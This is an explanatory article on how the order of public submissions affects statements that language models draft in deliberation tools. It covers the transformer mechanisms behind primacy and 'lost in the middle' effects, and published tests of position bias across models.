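# Position and order effects when language models aggregate public submissions

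## How a model turns many submissions into one statement, and where order enters

Governments, city councils and researchers use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read public submissions. The model takes in hundreds of comments, survey answers or speeches and writes a summary, a set of themes or a consensus statement, a text that as many participants as possible can accept. Bowling Green, Kentucky, gathered nearly 4,000 online responses and more than a million votes in a month (Tech Brew, 2025), and local leaders summarized them with a tool from Google's Jigsaw division.

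A submission is one participant's text as it appears in the model's input. The model receives the submissions in some order. When people wrote independently, that order holds no information about what the group thinks, but changing it can still change whose views appear in the result. The size of this effect depends on the model and the task.

### From 300 answers to one prompt

Suppose a city asks whether a bus lane should replace the parking on a shopping street. Three hundred people answer in about 150 words each, and a model must write one paragraph for all of them.

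Software first cuts the answers into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so this consultation's 45,000 words come to about 60,000 tokens. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) used a version of Claude with a window of about 8,000 tokens to find topics in comments from Polis, a platform where people post short statements and vote on each other's. Because of the small window, they had to feed in the comments in batches and then merge the topics the model had found. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the largest windows grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, so the 300 answers now fit easily into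 one prompt.

A larger context window fits more submissions, but they still appear one after another because a prompt is a single string of tokens. The code that builds the prompt joins the rows of a spreadsheet, putting one resident's submission first and another's last. A submission's place in this order is its slot. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can respond differently to the same text in a different slot.

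The city can summarize all 300 submissions in one prompt (flat summarization), or summarize each submission or batch first and then combine those summaries (hierarchical summarization). Tessler and colleagues sketch a hierarchical version for 1,000 residents, with 100 virtual tables of ten people, then ten clusters of ten tables, then one final round across the clusters. With 300 people, there would be thirty tables and three clusters. If the code fills the tables from the top of the list, the list order determines who shares a table as well as who comes first at it.

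Whichever layout the city picks, the model can do two separate jobs. In drafting, it reads many submissions and writes a statement. In scoring, it estimates how well a finished draft suits a particular person. A drafting prompt has to hold many submissions, while a scoring prompt may need only one, and most of what follows about order depends on that difference.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to find common ground among people who disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues describe how it works:

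1. A generative model receives the question and everybody's opinions and writes a number of candidate statements, for example 32. The prompt contains the whole list of submissions, so order enters here.
2. A reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, receives one participant's opinion and one candidate and estimates how much that person would agree. No other participant appears in the prompt. With 300 residents and 32 drafts the system would make 9,600 such predictions.
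3. The predictions give each participant a ranking of the drafts, and the system treats the rankings as ballots in a simulated election. It uses the Schulze method, which counts, for every pair of drafts, how many ballots prefer one to the other, and resolves cycles by comparing chains of these pairwise wins. The counts are the same whichever ballot comes first.
4. Participants write critiques of the winning statement. The generative model receives the critiques together with the original opinions and the winner, and it drafts again. Order enters a second time, now through two lists.

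An earlier system from the same laboratory, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to sample 16 drafts for each small group. The researchers put the opinions in a new random order for each draft to make the drafts more varied and the system less dependent on order. Instead of holding an election, they combined the predicted agreement scores. The main version averaged them, and an average does not depend on the order of the scores either.

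When the developers removed parts of the Habermas Machine in turn, they found that the selection step, a simulated election, contributed most to the statements that groups endorsed. But the election can choose only among the drafts it is given. If the point made by the resident in slot 150 is missing from all 32 drafts, even a fair count cannot restore it. When Bakker and colleagues silently left some group members' opinions out of the prompt, those members were more likely to dissent from the statement.

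Both systems worked with groups of five people at most. A list of five short opinions has hardly any middle, so good results at that size are weak evidence of how well a system would handle a list of 300.

### Generative social choice

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) approaches the problem using voting theory. It uses two types of language model query to produce a slate of k statements that represents n people proportionally.

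The discriminative query, DISC(i, α), takes one participant i and one statement α. It returns the utility uᵢ(α), a number for how well α captures that person's view. This is scoring. The generative query, GEN(S, r), is drafting. It takes a group S and returns the statement whose r-th highest utility in the group is as large as possible:

GEN(S, r) = argmax over α of the r-th largest value in { uᵢ(α) : i ∈ S }

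When r = 1, the statement has to please only one person, and when r equals the size of the group, it has to leave the least satisfied member as well off as possible. To produce k statements for n people, the procedure asks for a statement that suits about n/k people, assigns it to the n/k people who like it best, removes those people from the pool and repeats. A city that wants one paragraph for 300 residents sets k = 1, so the procedure makes a single query, GEN(S, 300), where S is the set of all 300 residents.

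Formally, this query cannot depend on order, because S is an unordered set. But the prompt that carries out the query must list the submissions in some order. The prompt also gets longer in proportion to the number of participants, which is one reason Fish and colleagues avoid giving the drafting model all the submissions at once.

Fish and colleagues' pilot of August 2024 used GPT-4o and the views of 100 US residents on abortion. The model first summarized each person's answers separately. It then rated how far each person agreed with 50 points drawn at random from those summaries, and a clustering algorithm used the ratings to pick groups of people who might accept a common statement. After that, the model drafted statements from a prompt that listed at most twenty participants. The discriminative query scored the drafts, and the system kept the best. An earlier version had done all of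 this in a single call. In that version, GPT-4o wrote good statements for a given group but struggled to work out who belonged in it, so the researchers moved that task out of the prompt.

Scoring is almost free of order effects in this design. Each scoring prompt lists one person's answers and past ratings in sequence, but it includes no one else's. Order can still matter when two people like a statement equally, because some rule has to decide which of them leaves the pool, and a poorly chosen rule would remove whoever comes first in the file. Fish and colleagues use the model's expected rating, a decimal, instead of a whole number, which makes ties rarer.

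For comparison, they also tried flat drafting, in which GPT-4o received the answers of all 100 people in one prompt and wrote five statements directly. In a fresh sample of 100 residents, 84 said that their statement from the full pipeline captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for the flat version. This gap is modest, and the two systems differ in much besides the length of the list, so the result is not clear evidence about the effect of order.

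In the follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) drop the assumption that the model answers its queries perfectly. They prove that the slate stays approximately proportional when drafts fall short of the best possible ones by a stated factor. Order effects can still occur within this margin. Suppose the best statement would win 100 supporters and the model reliably finds one with at least 80. Two orderings of the same list may then yield different statements with 80 supporters each. Both satisfy the guarantee, though they may please different people.

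### Orders that occur in practice

Submissions are in random order only if someone decides to randomize them. A survey platform typically exports answers by arrival time. A regulator's docket numbers also run close to arrival time, since staff number comments as they process them. Other files are alphabetical, or group trade bodies, charities and private individuals in separate blocks. All of these orders can correlate with opinion. When a campaign emails a template to its members, their submissions fill a run of adjacent rows within a day, and in an alphabetical file every group whose name starts with "Association of" appears near the top.

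The UK government has published the source code of ThemeFinder, the package behind its Consult tool. According to the package's *API reference*, ThemeFinder by default splits responses into batches of 50 in sequence, so the 300 residents' responses make six batches. Staff can instead group responses by a column of the table, such as type of respondent. The model names themes for each batch, and the package then merges the themes, 75 at a time, repeating this while more than 30 remain and shuffling the themes after each pass. It has no documented step that shuffles the responses themselves, so a team that wants them in random order has to shuffle the file before loading it.

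Sensemaker, the tool that Bowling Green used, also works in batches. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* for version 1.0.0, the model sorts statements into topics batch by batch, summarizes each subtopic and then summarizes the summaries. For the sections on common ground and disagreement, the tool uses vote counts to choose which statements the model reads, ignoring any with fewer than 20 votes. The documentation doesn't describe any shuffling. Jigsaw checked stability from run to run and found that comments landed in the same topics about 90% of the time. It also supplies a script that summarizes one file several times. But repeated runs on an unchanged file measure only the model's randomness, and an operator would have to reorder the statements to see the effect of order.

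Smaller teams sometimes start with a simpler method. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models*, from London's public-sector innovation office, describes a test in which staff pasted responses into a chatbot by hand. Large consultations did not fit into a single query, and the analysis left out some responses.

### Permutation invariance, position bias and order sensitivity

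Write S = (s₁, …, sₙ) for the list of submissions. A permutation π is one particular ordering of the list, and πS is the same list in that ordering. Let f be the whole system, from the list to the finished statement. The system has permutation invariance if

f(πS) = f(S) for every ordering π.

Three hundred submissions have 300! orderings, a number with 615 digits, so any test can only sample them. A language model's output is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce different paragraphs. The condition therefore requires each possible output y to have the same probability under every ordering π of the submissions S: P(y | πS) = P(y | S).

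Order sensitivity is any failure of this condition. Position bias is a narrower kind of order sensitivity, in which a submission systematically gains or loses influence because of its slot, whatever its text. A system can be sensitive to order without favoring any slot.

Four comments on the bus lane are enough to distinguish the two. A commuter wants the lane because the buses run late. A shopkeeper opposes it because customers park there. A courier asks for loading bays, and a parent asks for a crossing by the school. The paragraph has room for three of these points, and the comments can be ordered in 24 ways. The table compares three invented systems.

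| System | Comment left out | Appearances by slot (1, 2, 3, 4) | Appearances by author (commuter, shopkeeper, courier, parent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Whichever stands in slot 3 | 24, 24, 0, 24 | 18, 18, 18, 18 |
| Order sensitivity without position bias | The parent's if the commuter comes before the shopkeeper, otherwise the courier's | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 24, 24, 12, 12 |
| Permutation invariance | Always the parent's | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 24, 24, 24, 0 |

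A tally by slot reveals the bias in the biased system. It does not reveal the problem with the order-sensitive system, where the order of two other people's comments determines whether the courier's point survives. These effects even out over all 24 orderings, but a real consultation usually uses only one, so the averaging does little to help the courier. The invariant system produces the same result in every ordering, but it ignores the parent each time. Invariance therefore removes only one source of unfairness, and Fish and colleagues likewise argue that treating participants symmetrically is not enough to make a process democratic.

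Common forms of position bias include primacy, where the first submissions have extra influence, and recency, where the last ones do. In a third form, "lost in the middle," the model uses material in the middle of the input less than material at either end. If influence falls steadily from slot 1 to slot 300, the system shows only primacy, because submissions in the middle still have more influence than those at the end.

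### Independent comments and debates

When comments are independent, it is fair to ask that their order not affect the model's statement. A resident's comment may be in row 212 because of when she sent it or the first letter of her surname, and neither is a reason to give it more or less weight. Ballot counting meets the same standard, since the order in which officials count the ballots does not change the total.

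Arrival time can be informative, for instance when the council changes its plan halfway through the consultation and the early comments concern a different street layout. The date or plan version can then be included in the text of each submission, so that the information is kept whatever order the submissions are placed in.

In a debate, however, the order of speeches affects their meaning. If a speech attacking "the figure we have just heard" comes before the figure, the reader cannot tell which figure it means. If a speaker opposes a bill and later concedes the point, swapping the two speeches makes the speaker seem to end up opposed. A summary that stayed the same under every ordering would therefore ignore part of what was said. It is more reasonable to require only that the output stay the same under orderings that keep each reply after the text it answers.

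Some consultations mix independent submissions with replies. In the Habermas Machine, participants never address one another, so their opinions can appear in any order. Their critiques have to follow the statement they criticize, but can appear in any order among themselves. On Polis, people see and vote on other participants' statements and can then add their own, so a few statements will answer earlier ones even though each has to make sense on its own for voting. When speeches respond to one another, extra weight on the last speaker may reflect recency bias, or it may correctly reflect where the argument ended up. To tell which, a tester has to compare orderings that keep each reply after the speech it answers.

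## Why a transformer's reading depends on order

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an early model, has 12 layers, and BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, has 70. Attention is the only operation within a layer that moves information from one token to another, so the order of the submissions affects the output through attention.

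### Attention, the causal mask and position

For every token, the network computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, a layer computes a score by comparing that token's query with the key of each available token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer uses those weights to average the values. In "the bus was late because it got stuck", a trained model can put a large weight on "bus" when updating "it".

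This calculation alone does not depend on order, because a weighted average is the same whichever item comes first. The causal mask and positional encoding make the result depend on order.

The causal mask removes all later tokens from the average. Chatbot models learn by predicting the next token, and the mask prevents them from using that token to make the prediction. The network therefore processes the submission in slot 1 without any of the others, while its vectors for the submission in slot 300 can include information from the 299 before it. Moving the courier's comment from the front of the list to the back changes the vectors that represent it.

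Positional encoding adds information about each token's position. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The more common RoPE, which the Llama and Qwen models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. Both can weaken links between distant tokens, though RoPE does so much more gently. A model needs word order to distinguish "the lane helps buses and hurts shops" from "the lane helps shops and hurts buses". But a standard encoding treats the order of comments in a file the same way as the order of words in a comment, even though the order of comments carries no meaning.

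Transformers also have residual connections. A layer adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so part of the token's own information can pass through many layers unchanged.

### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose the four bus-lane comments are one word each: "buses", "parking", "loading" and "crossing". The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so what matters is how much information about each word that vector contains.

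*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) assumes that attention is uniform before training, when queries and keys are random and the scores carry no information. Each token then gives equal weight to itself and to every earlier token. After one layer, "buses" is still only itself, "parking" is half "buses" and half "parking", "loading" is one third each of the first three words, and "crossing" is one quarter each of all four.

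In the second layer, the last position again averages all four vectors, but three of them are now mixtures. Its weights on the original words are:

- buses: ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 25/48 = 0.52
- parking: ¼ × (½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 13/48 = 0.27
- loading: ¼ × (⅓ + ¼) = 7/48 = 0.15
- crossing: ¼ × ¼ = 3/48 = 0.06

This primacy effect arises without any preference for the first word, because "buses" is present in all four vectors that the second layer averages, while "crossing" is present in only one.

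Now let each layer be half attention and half residual connection. Over two layers, a quarter of the signal skips attention both times, half goes through it once, and a quarter goes through it twice. The skipped part stays entirely at the last word. A single pass spreads its share evenly, and a double pass follows the weights above:

- buses: ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.52 = 0.26
- parking: ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.27 = 0.19
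- loading: ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.15 = 0.16
- crossing: ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.06 = 0.39

The result is a U shape, with more weight at both ends than in the middle. This shape disappears as more identical layers are added. From the fifth layer on, "crossing" has less weight than "loading", and after ten layers "buses" has nearly all the weight.

| Network | buses | parking | loading | crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
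| One layer, attention only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, half attention and half residual | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Ten layers, half attention and half residual | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

### From four tokens to deep networks

The drift toward the first token does not require uniform attention. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved it for any causal attention with bounded weights and no residual connections. After t layers, the weight on token j satisfies

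weight on token j ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ for every j > 1,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks exponentially with depth, so in the limit the first token holds all the weight. The proof relies on a property of softmax, which never outputs a weight of exactly zero. Every layer therefore moves at least a little weight to the first token, and the mask prevents any from leaving it.

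Positional encoding counteracts this drift. For ALiBi with a penalty of m per token of distance, Wu and colleagues found that the most heavily weighted token is about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens from the end, where t is the number of layers. With m = 0.1 and 24 layers, that is 228 tokens, slightly more than one 150-word answer. Doubling the layers doubles the distance. The most heavily weighted token can therefore be somewhere other than the two ends of the input.

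Pretrained models do not put all their weight on the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) addressed it by letting the share of attention vary by layer. They proved that later tokens keep some weight if these shares add up to a finite total over infinitely many layers. If the total is infinite, as with any constant share, all the weight goes to the first token.

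They then measured the shares in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, including BLOOM, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They compared the theory's predicted profile with each token's actual influence, which is how much a small change to that token alters the model's next-word prediction. The average gap was 0.09, on a scale where 1 means all the weight is at the wrong end. The gap was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mixture.

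The fit is close, but it depends on measurements of the trained models' mixing shares and, for models with RoPE, their attention patterns. The result therefore cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of training.

Chowdhury avoids this problem by studying networks with random weights. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the input, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. With attention alone, the influence at x on the last position is

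ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

This is flat for one layer, but for two or more it rises without limit toward the start, a feature Chowdhury calls the primacy tail. If attention makes up a share α of each of H layers, residual connections add a spike, the recency anchor, of size (1 − α)ᴴ at the last token. With 24 layers, the spike's size is 0.29 when α is 0.05, but less than one in ten million when α is 0.5.

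In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with 2,048 tokens of input, measured influence followed the predicted U shape with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, since rotating random vectors leaves them random. RoPE therefore cannot cause the U shape before training, though it may still affect the curve afterwards.

Chowdhury also argues that ordinary training does not flatten the curve. The ratio of the highest to the lowest influence was about 100 in the untrained network and about 1,000 in the pretrained version. In a separate run, the middle lost influence relative to the end over a new network's first 100 training steps. That run used one sequence per step from a pool of 50 documents, so the comparison with the fully pretrained model is better evidence.

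Training did change the details. The recency anchor spread over the last 10 to 15% of the tokens. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, influence also spiked at the boundaries between them. A list of submissions has many such boundaries, so the influence curve in a real prompt may be far from smooth.

The U shape is not inevitable, even in theory. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that satisfies their assumptions about masked attention but puts 84% of the weight on the middle token. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by tracing the output's sensitivity backward through the layers. The mask can amplify early positions, and residual connections can preserve an existing emphasis on the end, but neither forces a U shape by itself.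 The paper's conditions for a U shape are sufficient but not necessary. Its simulation produced a U, but it had only 48 positions and was designed to take 85% of its output signal from the last one.

### Attention sinks

Attention heads are the parallel units that compute attention within a layer. In trained models, many of them put most of their weight on the first token, even when it has little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Wu and colleagues explain the sink by the first token's position, since it is the only token that can reach every other token through the mask. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the sink to a small circuit spanning two blocks of the network and found that it needs no meaningful content. Something similar happens in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information forward in a running state instead of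 using standard attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token's share grows with depth until it dominates the final layers.

The first token is usually a start marker or the beginning of the system's instructions, so a large weight on the sink does not necessarily mean that the first submission has a large influence. Researchers disagree about what the sink does. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes one view that it lets a head do nothing, which limits how much the tokens mix, and another that it carries information about the whole input.

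### Training as the cause

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang attribute the U shape to what models have to retrieve during training (*Lost in the Middle*, 2025). They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama-3.2 model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. In one task the model had to recall the whole list in any order, and in another only the last one to seven words.

Training on the whole list produced primacy, mainly as a tendency to start recall at the beginning of the list, since the models recalled nearly every word. Training on the last few words produced recency. When the researchers combined the tasks, both GPT-2 models showed a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model still recalled almost everything but tended to start from either end of the list.

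On the whole-list task, a recurrent network, which reads from left to right without a transformer's attention, also showed primacy. T5, whose encoder lets each token use the tokens on both sides, did not. The two models differ in more than reading direction, so the comparison supports a role for left-to-right processing but can't separate it from the other differences. When the researchers disrupted the attention layers containing strong sinks, primacy disappeared and whole-list recall fell, while recall of the last few words barely changed.

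Wu and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that the training data plays a role. They trained small attention-only networks to find the matching item among eight. When the match was equally likely to be in any position during training, deeper networks favored earlier positions more strongly, with no U shape. The U shape appeared when the match was always first or last in training and the network had a positional encoding.

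The two explanations are compatible, partly because they concern different quantities. Chowdhury measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, while Salvatore and colleagues measure whether the model can recall a word. The Llama model's near-perfect recall shows that a model can use every position even when it treats the ends differently. The architecture plausibly gives the network an uneven starting point, which training then strengthens or offsets depending on where useful information tends to be.

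### Measurements layer by layer

The results in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) seem at first to contradict the theory. The researchers tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B by sliding a ten-word window along each text, so that the same words passed through every position. At each layer they estimated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction. The last fifth of the window accounted for 30 to 40% of the total contribution in the early layers, and the last word accounted for almost all of it by the final layer. Primacy was weak and declined with depth, whereas Wu and colleagues predict that it grows.

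Much of this conflict arises because the methods track different things. Wu and colleagues trace information back to the word where it entered the network, while Rahimi and colleagues ask which position holds the useful information at a given layer. The model computes its prediction from the last position, so the information has to end up there, even if it came from the first word.

The profiles were almost identical across texts, even with the words scrambled (correlations above 0.99). This is good evidence that trained models have positional biases that do not depend on content. But ten words are only a fraction of one resident's answer, and with 50-word windows the middle became noticeably weaker.

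### From tokens to submissions

The theory and these measurements are reason to expect, by default, that a model reading from left to right will use positions unevenly, often favoring the beginning and end. The city cannot use them to predict how many points its summary will lose from the middle of the list.

A prompt rarely begins or ends with a submission. In the bus-lane consultation, the council's question and the instructions may come before the first resident's answer, and more instructions may follow the last. Once the model starts writing, the latest token is part of its own summary. The recency anchor applies to that token, so it doesn't directly favor the resident in slot 300. Any advantage for the last submissions has to come from positional encoding or from patterns learned in training.

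The measurements are also hard to apply to the full prompt because of its length. It has about 60,000 tokens, while the longest inputs measured had 2,048, about ten of the residents' answers. A 150-word summary takes about 200 predictions, each from a new final position, and a profile for one prediction doesn't show how the effects accumulate. Content matters too, because a trained model can put a large weight on a relevant passage wherever it appears. If forty residents ask for loading bays, the request appears throughout the list, so low weight on the middle may not affect it. A request that only the resident in slot 150 makes is more likely to be affected.

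Finally, influence on the next word is different from inclusion in a summary. Chowdhury does not claim that the gradient measure captures retrieval accuracy, and Huan and Yuan list predicting that accuracy in large models as an open problem. Measuring how much a trained model misses requires testing its output, for example by hiding a fact at different depths of a long input.

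## Tests that hide one fact in a long input

Suppose only one of the 300 residents mentions that the shopping street floods every November. A tester can put that comment first in the list, ask the model when the street floods, then move the comment to slot 150 or slot 300 and ask again. If the model answers correctly less often when the comment is in the middle, its position must be the reason, because nothing else has changed. Researchers call this a needle-in-a-haystack test. They repeat it over hundreds of questions and plot accuracy by slot. The line is flat if position has no effect, and U-shaped if the model misses facts in the middle more often than facts at either end.

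### The 2023 result

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers paired each of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. They surrounded that paragraph with up to 29 distractors, which were passages that a search system rated as relevant but that did not contain the answer. The question came after the documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 documents and with no documents, where the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

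| Model | Slot 1 | Slot 5 | Slot 10 | Slot 15 | Slot 20 | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points when the answer moved from slot 1 to slot 10, where the model did slightly worse than with no documents. This was the largest drop among the four models. Scores for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points, so the size of the effect already depended heavily on the model in 2023.

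The U shape persisted when Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, and when they drew the distractors at random from Wikipedia, which made the task easier. The Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate only when the fact was near the end of the input, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion were more accurate when it was near either end.

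### Newer models, four languages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test in October 2026 with models ranging from 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B) to 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4). They used 500 questions in each of four languages, with 20 documents per question and the answer in slot 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20, for a total of 2,500 prompts per model and language. The question again came last. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst slot, with reasoning modes switched off.

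| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
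| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

These gaps are far smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's, and they somewhat overstate the bias, because chance differences between positions also widen the gap between best and worst. Most models still produced a shallow U-shaped curve. The comparison with the 2023 results is not exact, because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, which makes the right document easier to spot than among passages chosen for their relevance.

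Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but their figures support this mainly among the smaller models. The average gap halves between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V4 has the same average gap as Qwen3-8B, 4.1 points, despite being 200 times larger. Only GPT-5.2 has a clearly smaller gap than the other models.

Gaps were often larger outside English. They averaged 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. No language was worse for every model. Both DeepSeek models had their largest gaps in Arabic, where GPT-5.2 had its smallest. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), which covered English, German, Russian, Hindi and Vietnamese, likewise found that position bias depends mainly on the model, with some variation by language. A city that receives comments in several languages can't assume that a result for English holds for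 the others.

Li and colleagues also gave the same models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct option through positions A to D. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on the correct option's position, compared with 2.7 points in the document test. A small position effect on one task is therefore weak evidence that the effect will be small on other tasks.

In reasoning mode, a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Li and colleagues tested this on the document task with DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and the curves became nearly flat. To see why, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and did not pick out the most relevant document in 28%. They found no clear reason for the remaining 34%.

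### Moving the task instead of the evidence

Five months earlier, *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had reported drops of up to 94 points. The researchers placed a whole grade-school math problem, including its question, either in the middle or at the end of an input padded with filler text. The filler was other math problems with worked solutions, math problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news.

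The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of an input of about 64,000 tokens, which is close to the length of the bus-lane consultation.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | not tested |
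| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | not tested |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | not tested |

Each condition used 50 problems, so a single accuracy figure can be off by about 14 points either way. The large drops are well outside that range. The size of the drop is less certain for some models. When Zhang and colleagues reran DeepSeek-V3.2 on unanswered problems with a different random seed, its accuracy in the middle was 90% instead of 76%.

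Newer releases did better than their predecessors when the filler had worked solutions, but all nine models lost accuracy when the filler was unanswered problems. Reasoning did not prevent this loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, which had reasoning switched on, did not clearly differ from GLM-5.1, which had it off. On four-option science questions, all nine models also scored 6 to 40 points lower when the question was in the middle of an 8,000-token input, though only Qwen's drop was statistically clear.

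Zhang and colleagues then tested repetition at 8,000 tokens, placing the problem either twice in the middle or once in the middle and once at the end. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. The filler was worked solutions for Qwen and unanswered problems for the other models, so the rows show how each model responded to repetition but should not be used to rank the models.

| Model | End | Middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
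|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98 | 22 | 70 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 68 | 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 64 | 74 | 92 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 86 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 94 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94 | 40 | 92 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 84 | 98 |

Repeating the problem in the middle helped Kimi k2.5 a great deal, DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly and Qwen not at all. Repeating it at the end brought every model to within four points of its accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. Recovery was less reliable at 64,000 tokens. Two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested at that length recovered fully, but Qwen remained 10 points short and GLM-4.7-FlashX 12 points short.

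### Why both studies can be right

Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning. Its performance barely changed with the fact's position in one study, but in the other it was 22 points worse when the fact was in the middle, so the difference must come largely from the tests.

Li and colleagues varied the position of the evidence and always put the question last, so the model read the question just before answering, whereas Zhang and colleagues varied the position of the question itself. When their target problem was in the middle, the input ended with a filler problem, and the model first had to identify which problem to solve. Its wrong answers suggest that it often solved a filler problem instead. Across the five models in the first round of tests, 76% of errors matched the answer to a filler problem when the target was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. When the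 target was in the middle of worked solutions at 8,000 tokens, every wrong answer from Qwen was the answer to the last filler problem.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may explain part of what they call positional sensitivity. Most models lost almost nothing when the input contained only one math problem surrounded by unrelated prose, which supports this explanation. Qwen, however, lost about 30 points among news and Wikipedia text, so it seems to have trouble with the middle of an input even without competing questions.

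The position of the instruction also mattered in other experiments. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that when a question came before an unrelated chat history, models tended to answer the last message in the chat. They recommend putting the question at the end. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), repeating the task description near the end of a long input improved accuracy. On the multilingual benchmark *MGAL* (2026), models were better at filling blanks in a document when the instructions were closer to the blank.

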